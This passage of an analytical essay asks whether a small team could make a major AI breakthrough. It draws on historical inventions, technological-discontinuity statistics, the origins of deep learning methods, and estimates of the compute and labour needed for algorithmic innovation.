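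One programmer, or perhaps a few, wrote Bitcoin, and it ran on home computers. Securing it took vastly more resources, because anyone with most of the network's computing power can rewrite the ledger. By 2017 the network had over a trillion times as much computing power as in its early days. Nakamoto never had to raise money for this, because the design gave other people a reason to pay for it.

### The nuclear chain reaction

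Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, a year after James Chadwick discovered the neutron. If an atom absorbed one neutron and released two, those could set off two more atoms, which could set off four, and so on.

The growth of a chain reaction depends on the average number of new reactions that each reaction causes, which physicists call k. After n rounds, one reaction has become kⁿ. With k = 2, 80 rounds produce about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. With k = 0.9, the process dies out.

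Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, but he didn't know which element would work, and none he investigated did. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the answer in Berlin in December 1938, when they discovered that neutrons could produce much lighter elements from uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the atoms were splitting. In early 1939 several groups, including Szilard's, confirmed that the splitting atoms released spare neutrons.

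Enrico Fermi's team then had to find an arrangement in which k exceeded 1. The uranium needed a material such as graphite to slow the neutrons down, but impurities in either material absorbed them. In 1941, a test pile at Columbia University showed that k would have been only 0.87 for that design, even in an infinitely large pile. The team needed much purer materials, and chemical companies had to produce them by the tonne. The first reactor reached a self-sustaining reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, with about 350 tonnes of graphite and more than 40 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide.

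Even that was far from a weapon. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). Szilard had the right idea almost a decade before anyone could make it work, and for the first five years he lacked a fact he couldn't have deduced by reasoning alone.

### Complete on paper, or only once built?

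| | What the inventors inherited | What they added | Who checked or completed it | What it cost to make it work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aeroplane** | Lilienthal's data, Chanute's advice, petrol engines | Control by twisting the wings, better wing data, a propeller theory | The Wrights by 1905, then an industry | Under $1,000 and years of their own labour |
| **Special relativity** | Lorentz's early work, Poincaré's ideas about clocks, published experiments | A derivation from two assumptions, without an ether | Planck, Minkowski and experimental physicists | One person's time, plus other people's laboratories for the tests |
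| **Gaps between primes** | The 2005 method and estimates from the 1980s | A slightly higher exponent | Journal referees; Maynard and Polymath lowered the limit | One person's time |
| **Bitcoin** | Linked records, puzzles, keys as pseudonyms | Payment for keeping the ledger honest | Open-source developers, academics and the network's users | Little to write, but enormous computing power to secure |
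| **Chain reaction** | The discovery of the neutron | The idea of a reaction that multiplies | Hahn, Strassmann, Meitner, Frisch, Fermi's team and the Manhattan Project | About $23 billion for the bomb |

All five depended heavily on earlier ideas. They differed in the work that remained after the idea, and this explains better than the amount of inheritance why one person could finish some of them but not others. A proof is complete when the argument is correct, and specialists can check it by reading. One person can also finish a short program, because it takes few resources to run and almost none to copy. A device that needs special materials or large experiments usually requires an organisation.

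The Wrights are the obvious exception, since they built a device themselves, with their own savings. They could do so because they could test their designs cheaply in a wind tunnel, where a model wing took little time to make and a bad one injured nobody. Hiram Maxim, by contrast, spent $100,000 on a full-sized machine and then gave up. Physical devices are therefore within reach of a small team if it can learn most of what it needs from small tests.

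But small tests can mislead. As boys, the Wrights had a toy helicopter that flew well, but the larger they made their copies, the worse the copies flew. They did not know that a machine twice as long needs about eight times the power. To rely on a small test, a team has to know how the result changes with size.

There is a good case for comparing general intelligence to a program, because it would run on existing computers and needs no rare material that only a government can obtain. If the right method were short and learned from little experience, one person could write it, run it and improve it in an afternoon of experiments. Like Nakamoto, that person might combine ideas from fields whose researchers rarely talk to each other. Once the program worked, anyone with a suitable computer could have a copy.

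An AI breakthrough is arguably more like a device than a proof, because nobody can deduce what a learning program will be able to do by reading it. Someone has to train and test it, and if that takes huge amounts of data and compute, the tests become something like Fermi's pile. Hand-written rules are easier to inspect, but they still have to work in a world that their author can't fully describe. Referees can check a proof in weeks, whereas people still disagree about how to recognise general intelligence.

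I find the comparison with a proof the least convincing, because even a correct theory of intelligence would need experiments, as relativity did. Whether a small group could afford them depends on how well cheap tests predict the full system's performance. The chain reaction is more encouraging than its cost suggests, because Fermi's team could measure k in piles far too small to sustain a reaction. Before building the reactor, they therefore knew how much better their materials had to be. A small AI project would need a similar measurement if its method worked only at great scale.

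### How often does technology jump?

Five famous successes can't show how often such breakthroughs happen, and anyone could pick five others to support a different conclusion. The largest attempt to study the history of technology more systematically is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts. It studied sudden jumps in performance regardless of who produced them, so it provides only indirect evidence about small teams.

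To find possible jumps, the researchers drew on their own knowledge, searched online and offered the public rewards for suggestions. They then chose something to measure, such as the longest bridge span, and collected historical data. For each new record, they calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend it had arrived. Suppose a figure of 600 had been rising by two a year, and five years later it reached 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the record arrived 95 years early.

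AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that produced large, robust jumps. It called a jump large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and robust if the researchers judged it a clear break from the past trend. Another 53 events produced jumps of at least ten years that were smaller or less clear. About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, but the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to have them. Someone from the project explained in a comment on *a prior for technological discontinuities* that the 32% covers only candidates that had passed earlier rounds of selection. The share among all technologies must be lower, perhaps much lower.

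On average, each trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or a 2% chance of one over 20 years. This is a weak guide to general intelligence, partly because the result depends so much on the metric. For example, nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but they were not clearly more cost-effective than ordinary explosives.

The Wrights' aeroplane was important, but it was not a jump in speed. Grace notes that its top speed was about 30 miles an hour, so it would have been only about six years ahead of ocean liners even if it could have crossed the Atlantic. The jump came in 1919, when a modified bomber made the first non-stop crossing at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. By then many companies had spent years improving aircraft. Because the first version of a breakthrough is often poor, a study of jumps in performance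 can miss one made by a small team.

The ten large jumps were mostly the work of big organisations. They include an Egyptian pyramid, a giant steamship, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge, an enormous German gun, the first intercontinental missile and the atomic bomb. One person could still matter a great deal to such a project. Cyrus Field persuaded other people to pay for the ships and cable for the Atlantic telegraph through years of failed attempts, and Grace thinks he may have brought it forward by years.

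The list is skewed towards big organisations partly because AI Impacts measured so many large objects, and it contains no mathematical proofs. Only two of its trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, came from AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years.

In 1987, small university teams in Texas and Alabama discovered a material that conducts electricity without resistance at above 90 kelvin, about three times the limit for the first material of its kind. Of the events on the list, this one most resembles a small project. The teams knew where to look because Johannes Bednorz and Alex Müller had discovered that first material at an IBM laboratory the year before. The teams could also mix a new sample, heat it in a furnace and test it within days.

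## Where did the breakthroughs of deep learning come from?

Much of the progress from early neural networks to today's language models came in five steps. Small university groups produced the first three, backpropagation, the LSTM and AlexNet, although control engineers had already found the mathematics of backpropagation. The last two, the transformer and the scaling of language models, came from companies.

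### Backpropagation

To train a network, a developer has to know how much each weight contributes to the error. The crude way is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and measure how the error changes, which takes a million runs for a million weights. Backpropagation finds the effect of every weight in one pass from the output back to the input, which takes about twice as much computation as running the network forward.

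Suppose a network has just two weights in a row. An input of 2 passes through a weight of 0.5 to give 1, then through a weight of 3 to give an output of 3, but the right answer is 2. If the error is half the squared difference, it rises here at the same rate as the output. The output rises by 1 per unit increase in the second weight, and by 3 × 2 = 6 per unit increase in the first. The calculation for the first weight reuses the result for the layer after it, which saves a lot of computation in a deep network.

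Several people discovered backpropagation independently. Engineers who were optimising flight paths had the essentials by about 1960. Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits the first explicit, efficient version for arbitrary networks to Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis, which didn't mention neural networks. Paul Werbos discussed applying it to neural networks in 1974 and did so in 1981. David Parker reinvented it in 1985, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making their own discovery, and Werbos's work went unappreciated until Parker found it.

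The 1986 paper added a demonstration that the middle layers of a network learn useful features by themselves. Small examples on an ordinary computer were enough to show this. Backpropagation did well at recognising handwritten digits, a standard test, but a rival method, the support vector machine, then did better. Machine learning researchers lost interest in backpropagation, while psychologists kept using it, as Hinton recalled in an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022).

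The idea is a very clear example of what Merton described as multiple discovery, in which several people discover the same thing independently. It was never likely to be lost, but AI researchers took decades to accept it.

### The LSTM

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds its state back in at each step. Backpropagation carries the error back through every step, multiplying it by some factor each time. If the factor is 0.9, only about 0.003% of the error remains after 100 steps. If it is 1.1, the error grows nearly 14,000-fold. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich, which Schmidhuber supervised, and Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues described it independently in 1994.

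Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published their solution, long short-term memory (LSTM), in 1997. In its later standard form, the network keeps a memory c and updates it like this:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

Here g is new information, and the network learns to set i and f, numbers between 0 and 1. i controls how much new information to write to the memory, and f controls how much of the old memory to keep. When f is 1, the error passes back through the memory without shrinking. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added f in 2000 because the original memory had no way to discard old information.

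Hochreiter and Schmidhuber could test the LSTM on short artificial sequences, so they needed very little compute. Showing that it was useful took much longer. Alex Graves, a former student of Schmidhuber's, used LSTMs to win handwriting contests in 2009, and in 2013 he and two colleagues in Toronto set a record on a standard speech benchmark. By 2016 Google was using LSTMs for translation, with far more text and hardware than Hochreiter had in 1997.

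### AlexNet

AlexNet is the best example in AI of a tiny team with cheap hardware changing the field. The team was Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students in Toronto, and their supervisor, Hinton. Krizhevsky trained the network in his bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two gaming GPUs (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*).

Most of AlexNet's design was old. It was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Yann LeCun had trained such networks with backpropagation to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s. AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, was much larger, with 60 million weights. It didn't fit in the three gigabytes of memory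 on one GPU, so they split it across two GPUs that exchanged data only at certain layers. They used simpler artificial neurons, which made training several times faster. To stop the network from memorising its examples, they randomly switched off half the neurons in some layers during training. Training took five or six days.

AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, taken from ImageNet, a dataset that Fei-Fei Li had started in 2006 against conventional wisdom. Her team collected images from the web and paid many online workers to label them. In 2007, Nvidia had released CUDA, which let programmers use its graphics chips for calculations other than graphics. Alex Krizhevsky, who wrote AlexNet's code, had already used CUDA to program convolutional networks.

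Li's team also ran an annual contest, which AlexNet won in 2012. Its top five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Hsu notes that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards.

A group in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland had come close a year earlier. Their network, DanNet, also ran on GPUs and won four image recognition contests in 2011, but the datasets were smaller and the wins did not persuade the field. Two small groups had much the same method at nearly the same time, and the group that used the harder public test got the credit.

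Three people did the work on AlexNet, but Li's dataset and Nvidia's chips had taken years of other people's labour and money.

### The transformer and scaling

The eight people at Google who designed the transformer in 2017 dropped recurrence and relied on attention, a method for deciding which other words matter to the word being processed. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio had added attention to recurrent translation networks in 2014. The Google team used this form:

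Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

For each word, the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. It compares the word's query with every key to get a score for each, and divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, to keep them from growing too large. It then turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1 and mixes the values in those proportions. A GPU can do this for all the words of a training text at once, whereas a recurrent network has to process them one at a time.

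"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017. The team trained the published models on a single machine with eight GPUs and tested them on a public translation benchmark that researchers already trusted. The team also released its code. By the end of 2018, both Google and OpenAI had built language models on the Transformer.

OpenAI then made the models bigger, from 117 million weights in 2018 to 1.5 billion in GPT-2 and more than 100 times as many in GPT-3. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that prediction error fell smoothly as compute C grew, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), so ten times the compute cut the error by about 11%. Researchers at Baidu had found similar curves in 2017. Making networks larger was an obvious idea, so OpenAI's contribution was to measure the trend and then spend a great deal of money on the expectation that it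 would continue.

GPT-3 needed a large cluster, which Microsoft supplied, and text that millions of people had put on the web. Small groups could try the finished model through a paid service but couldn't repeat the training. Checking the scaling measurements made by Kaplan's team also took a well-funded lab. In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that the team had recommended too little training data for a given model size.

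### Why good methods had to wait

The early history suggests that a small group can find a method, but that it gets attention only when other people can verify it with shared data, hardware and benchmarks. Backpropagation and the LSTM fit this pattern well. DanNet fits only if "shared data" means data that specialists consider a serious test. The transformer got attention almost immediately because the benchmarks and chips already existed. Scaling doesn't fit, because a large company made the discovery and only other large companies could check it.

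All five methods succeeded, however, and many others had good hardware and benchmarks but little influence, usually because something else worked better. A neglected idea may turn out to be as useful as the LSTM, but most are probably not very good.

Sara Hooker, then at Google, thinks hardware affects which ideas succeed more than researchers like to admit. Her paper *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) uses its title for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks were a poor match for ordinary processors, which do a few things at a time, and the GPUs that suited them were developed for computer games. In 2012, Google trained one large network on tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores, while Krizhevsky trained his on two GPUs. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind draw this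 comparison in Computer Architecture Today, though the two networks did different jobs.

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also explain why the advantage lasts. Software doesn't support other kinds of hardware because nobody uses them, and the lack of support keeps people from starting. Someone working outside deep learning may therefore get slow, disappointing results and be unable to tell whether the method or the hardware caused them.

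The best objection to Hooker is that the winning methods were not arbitrary. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) argues that brains and deep networks share the same basic principles, as large flexible networks that learn by prediction, even though they run on completely different hardware. If similar solutions work on such different hardware, luck with graphics chips can't fully explain why these methods won. The essay admits to overstating its case for effect, and how closely brains resemble deep networks is disputed. It also accepts that researchers have barely explored methods suited to brain-like chips, which form a parallel branch of technology.

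Hooker concedes that nobody can say with confidence what would have happened on other hardware. Her argument explains the long delay better than it shows that a superior approach lost. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can also shape hardware, for example by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available. That is reasonable advice for a university department with contacts at a chip company, but a lone programmer has little influence over what chip companies make.

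### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of systems that learn by trial and error, drew a different conclusion from the same history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. His examples include the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

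Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of building their own knowledge into AI systems because it helps at first. A researcher with a fixed computer and a two-year project has good reason to do it. The system then stops improving, while chips get cheaper and somebody else's simpler method overtakes it. Sutton thinks search and learning are the methods that keep improving with more computation.

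The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. His strongest objection is that successful systems still depend on human ingenuity, which has moved into designing the network, choosing the training procedure, and collecting and labeling the data. Convolutional networks work so well because people built in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Learning this from scratch would take many times more computation.

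Later work at least partly supports Sutton on that example. In 2020 a Google team developed an image transformer that had very little built-in knowledge of how pictures work. When trained only on ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million images, it did somewhat worse than good convolutional networks, but when trained on 300 million it did better. Built-in knowledge was a substitute for data, and Google had enough data to do without it. Brooks is still right that people designed the transformer and gathered the pictures.

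Sutton's lesson is both good and bad news for small groups, though it is often taken as only bad. It favours simple, general ideas, which one person can have, over huge collections of expert rules, which take an organisation to write. But if a general idea works well only with a lot of computation, a clever shortcut will do better in early tests. Sutton's answer was to wait for cheaper chips, but Brooks doubted that chips would keep getting cheaper. Brooks also complained that training was already too expensive for individuals and even large university departments.

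### Three contributions from outside the big laboratories

Some individuals have improved large language models since then. Jianlin Su, an engineer at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology, found a better way to represent word positions in a transformer, called rotary position embeddings. Attention by itself doesn't account for word order, so the original transformer added a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position. In 2021 Su described his method on his Chinese-language blog, and then in a paper with colleagues.

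Su wanted the score between two words to depend on how far apart they are, and not on where they sit in the text. He treated pairs of numbers in the queries and keys as points on a plane and rotated each by an angle proportional to the word's position:

(R(mθ)q) · (R(nθ)k) = q · R((n − m)θ)k

Here R(φ) is a rotation by the angle φ, q is the query at position m, and k is the key at position n. If θ is 10 degrees, the rotations of the words at positions 3 and 5 differ by 20 degrees, as do those at positions 103 and 105. Su could derive this with pen and paper.

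EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that works in public, noticed rotary position embedding within weeks of its publication, tested it and used it in GPT-J, its model with six billion weights. Google showed that it worked at scale in 2022 with PaLM, which had 540 billion weights, and Meta used it in LLaMA the next year. The method has since become a standard part of open-weight models.

Keller Jordan's optimizer, Muon, came out of a public contest. An optimizer is the rule that turns error measurements into changes in a model's weights. Jordan started the contest in 2024 to see how fast a small GPT-2-sized model could be trained to a fixed level of accuracy on eight data-centre GPUs. It began with a 45-minute run based on code by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. Contributors posted code and logs for every record, and by 2025 they had cut the time to under three minutes.

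Muon adjusts a layer's weights together as a matrix, or grid of numbers, rather than one by one. A proposed change to that matrix is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal, so strengths of 10 and 0.1 would both become about 1. This takes a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly. Jordan built on an earlier optimizer called Shampoo and on work by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse at MIT. He reported that Muon made the contest run about 1.35 times as fast.

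The contest helped provide a fair comparison, as ImageNet had for AlexNet. Researchers often claim to have beaten the standard optimizer, but many compare their own carefully tuned method with a badly tuned version of the standard one. In the contest, other people had a strong incentive to tune the standard optimizer well.

In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon, with two adjustments, needed only about half as much compute as the standard optimizer to reach the same result. Su, who had joined Moonshot by then, co-wrote the paper. The company later used a modified version of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. Later in 2025, a Stanford team found that the advantage of Muon and similar optimizers shrank as models grew, from about 1.4 times to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. Moonshot's result at a larger size suggests otherwise, so it is still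 unclear how large the gain is.

Bo Peng made a more ambitious attempt with RWKV, which replaces attention altogether. A transformer's memory use grows with the length of the text because it keeps the keys and values of every earlier word. RWKV keeps running totals instead. In simplified form,

aₜ = e^(−w) aₜ₋₁ + e^(kₜ) vₜ  and  bₜ = e^(−w) bₜ₋₁ + e^(kₜ)

where v is what the new word contributes, k is its importance and w sets how quickly old words fade. The network then uses a/b, a weighted average of everything it has read. Memory use stays constant, and developers can still train most of the network in parallel.

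Peng developed RWKV largely in public from 2021, starting from a design by Apple researchers. Volunteers joined him online, and EleutherAI and the company Stability AI supplied compute for models of up to 14 billion weights. Their 2023 paper, with about 30 authors, reported that RWKV performed comparably to transformers of similar size but warned that it could lose details from long texts. No company has shown that pure RWKV works at frontier scale. Some large models of 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, mix ordinary attention with recurrent layers related to RWKV's, but Alibaba took its recurrent layers from a separate line of work at MIT and Nvidia.

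These cases are encouraging for small groups with new ideas, though the least radical ideas were adopted most widely. A company could add rotary embeddings or Muon to an existing system and measure the effect, whereas adopting RWKV meant replacing the central part of the system. All three also stayed within deep learning. Someone with a completely different theory of intelligence can't offer it as a small change to an existing model.

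### Universities and companies

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) has the best count of who produced the innovations behind large language models. It examines the ten largest language models with public documentation up to June 2023 and traces 26 innovations in them to their origins. Google, not counting DeepMind, produced 14 of these, which were adopted 55 times in total across the ten models. OpenAI's innovations were adopted 19 times and Meta's 13 times.

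The count can't be used to compare companies with universities, because it leaves out innovations with only academic authors, such as Adam, the standard optimizer before Muon. It also counts an idea as industrial if a company employed any of its authors, so Su's rotary embeddings are on the list. Layer normalisation is also included, though it came from two Toronto researchers and Hinton, who was working part-time for Google. Cottier and colleagues describe their choice of innovations as somewhat arbitrary.

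Their list also shows how much one person can matter inside a big company. Nine of the 26 innovations come from six papers that Noam Shazeer wrote at Google, two as sole author and four with others. Three of the nine come from the original transformer paper, so the count slightly overstates his contribution, but it is still remarkable. At Google, Shazeer had colleagues to work with and computers to test his ideas on. Transformer reports that OpenAI hired him in 2026 to study new architectures.

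Universities have lost ground mainly in building large systems. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 counts a broader set of notable models, and companies produced nearly 90% of those in 2024, up from 60% in 2023. Universities were still the leading source of highly cited papers.

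Unequal access to compute explains much of this. OpenAI and Meta each increased the compute used in their largest training runs about a million-fold in six years, according to Cottier and colleagues, while the average for notable systems grew about 4,000-fold. Academic researchers surveyed in 2024 by Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University typically had one to eight GPUs at a time.

But university researchers can still develop methods that companies adopt, and they don't have to train a frontier model to do so. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published FlashAttention, which gives the same results as ordinary attention but moves less data in and out of the GPU's main memory. Developers could check its speed on a single chip, and the method spread quickly. In 2023 a Stanford team published a simpler way to train models on people's preferences, which Meta used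 for Llama 3.

New ideas are getting harder to trace because the leading companies publish less. Cottier and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 out of their study because too little about it was public. Outsiders' influence is visible mostly in open-weight models, whose makers describe their methods. It could be larger or smaller in closed models. Companies also hire outsiders. Google bought the AlexNet team's start-up, Su went to Moonshot, and Jordan joined OpenAI soon after releasing Muon.

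## How much compute does it take to discover a new method?

The inventors of the transformer needed one machine with eight GPUs, while DeepMind trained more than 400 models to correct OpenAI's advice about training data. Individual examples can support either side of an argument about small projects, so a count of many discoveries is more useful. The most detailed count comes from Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence.

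### A count of 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first round of training in which a language model learns to predict text. The list draws on two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their three predecessors. Both companies had described their training in unusual detail. Barnett selected methods by whether the developers used them, not by how often other researchers cited them.

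For each method, Barnett estimated two quantities from the paper that introduced it. The first is total operations, the sum of the FLOP used to train every model for the paper, including the variants researchers trained to compare design choices. The second is hardware capacity, the combined speed of their chips in TFLOP/s, or trillions of FLOP per second. A method can need a lot of one and little of the other. One GPU running for 1,000 hours does as many operations as 1,000 GPUs running for an hour, but researchers can't use it to test whether a method for coordinating 1,000 GPUs works.

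The examples below show the range of compute used to discover new methods. The last column gives the time 32 H100s would take to repeat the experiments at 40% of peak speed. An H100 is an Nvidia data-centre GPU rated at about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

| Method | Year | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) | Time on 32 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Byte-pair encoding** (splits text into word-pieces) | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 | 12 minutes |
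| **Transformer** | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 | 52 minutes |
| **ZeRO** (spreads a model's training memory across GPUs) | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 | Not enough GPUs |
| **Rotary position embeddings** | 2021 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 1,000 | 2 hours |
| **FlashAttention** | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | 14 hours |
| **DeepMind's scaling measurements** | 2022 | 1 × 10²³ | Unknown | 3 months |
| **Multi-token prediction** (trains a model to predict several word-pieces at once) | 2024 | 4 × 10²³ | Unknown | Nearly a year |

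The transformer team's eight P100 GPUs were together slower than one good gaming GPU is today, so a home computer with such a GPU could repeat all of the team's experiments in about two weeks.

Nine of the 36 methods took negligible FLOP to discover. Eight of these reorganise a calculation without changing its result, so researchers can check them by running the calculation briefly and measuring its speed, without training a whole model. But six of the nine needed hardware capable of 8,000 TFLOP/s or more, and for one of them researchers used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

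Barnett also found that researchers could still have developed about half of the methods under a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, which was between 1 and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. The two halves differ because a cap on FLOP allows all nine methods that use negligible FLOP, however many GPUs they need.

A small project with 32 H100s would have had more compute than either cap allows. Barnett found hardware figures for 23 methods, and 17 of them needed no more than 32,000 TFLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of 32 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, the project could perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. That is enough for any one method on the list, though the most compute-intensive would have taken almost the whole year.

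Discovering new methods is taking more compute over time. Excluding methods that used negligible FLOP, the number of operations used per method grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Chip performance per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so spending on the operations for a typical method nearly doubled annually.

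The finding that half the methods would have fit under a cap covers a whole decade, and the later years look much worse for small projects. All eight methods from 2024 exceeded the GPT-2 cap, and seven of them took at least 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. This doesn't prove that they needed so much. Researchers at Meta and DeepSeek had large clusters and could test their ideas on large models, and Barnett found that teams with more hardware used more operations. We can't tell from his data whether newer methods needed more compute or researchers just had more of it available.

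### What the count leaves out

Papers mostly report the experiments that worked, so Barnett's totals are lower than what researchers used, perhaps by a lot. This makes the count too optimistic for a small project, which also needs compute for its own failed experiments. How much this matters depends on the compute each attempt uses. On 32 H100s, a hundred failed attempts that each used as much compute as the transformer would take less than four days, but a hundred that each used as much as multi-token prediction would take almost a century.

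Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic data and other work, not all of which failed. These figures are rough, because Epoch AI combined reports of OpenAI's total spending with its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can copy it for much less. This helps small projects within deep learning, but a project outside the field has nobody to copy.

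Barnett also leaves out the compute used in earlier work, such as the years of experiments on attention and recurrent networks that preceded the transformer. This hardly matters for a project that stays within deep learning, because its researchers can read the earlier results instead of repeating the experiments. For a project outside deep learning, his estimate is too low, since the researchers would have to run many of the basic experiments themselves.

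Most of the papers introduce a method without showing that it works in very large models. Other researchers often show that later, and Barnett doesn't count the compute they use. This matters little if a company adopts a small project's idea, because the company pays for the large tests, as Google did with rotary embeddings. But if the small project has to build the system itself, Barnett's count understates the compute it needs, and some methods help only at a scale the project can't reach.

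The effect of including unpublished methods from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic is harder to predict. Their researchers have the most hardware, so their experiments are probably larger than those in open papers, which would make the count too optimistic about how little compute it takes to discover frontier methods. But some of the unpublished methods may have come from tests that used little compute. A small project would have to rediscover these methods however much compute they originally took.

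Barnett's count is too pessimistic because he recorded how much compute researchers used, not the minimum they needed. With a tight budget, they would test smaller models and stop unpromising runs sooner. He thinks they might also choose methods that take less compute to develop.

Nearly all the methods on the list improve a system that already worked. Only the transformer replaced the basic design, and none is an alternative to deep learning, because Barnett started from two deep learning models. His count is good evidence that many improvements within deep learning took little compute to find, but much weaker evidence about how much compute it would take to find a replacement.

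### Can thought replace experiments?

A researcher with few GPUs might try to compensate by thinking harder. They can drop bad ideas before testing them, design smaller experiments and choose the most informative ones. But some people think progress eventually depends on large experiments, however clever the researcher is.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it for research labour and compute. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress without more chips, but σ matters just as much to a small team. They used a standard formula:

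F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so more of one can largely make up for less of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the whole effort. At σ = 0, researchers need them in fixed proportions. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).)

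Suppose a team has L = 1 and γ = ½, and its compute falls from 1 to 1/100:

σ = 2: F = (½ × √(1/100) + ½ × √1)² ≈ 0.30

σ = ½: F = 1 / (½ × 100 + ½ × 1) ≈ 0.02

If σ = 2, the team keeps 30% of its research effort with 1% of the compute, and could make up the rest with 3.6 times as many researchers. If σ = ½, it keeps only 2%, however many researchers it adds. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, makes an assumption between these two, that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. A lab with a hundredth of the compute would then work at a tenth of the speed.

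Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices companies made as prices changed. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and σ is 2, a company that minimises its costs will use 2% more compute per employee. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and GPU rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They estimated σ at 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes.

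Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute in the formula with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about the largest models as these grow. This time they got σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thought is useless without extra experiments.

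An invented example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and companies end up with 1,000 times as much compute per employee. They have responded very strongly to the fall in price, which implies σ = 3. But suppose the frontier model has also grown, so that an experiment on it needs 1,000 times as much compute. Each frontier experiment now costs 100 times as much, yet companies still run as many per employee as before. They haven't responded to the price of experiments at all, which implies σ = 0.

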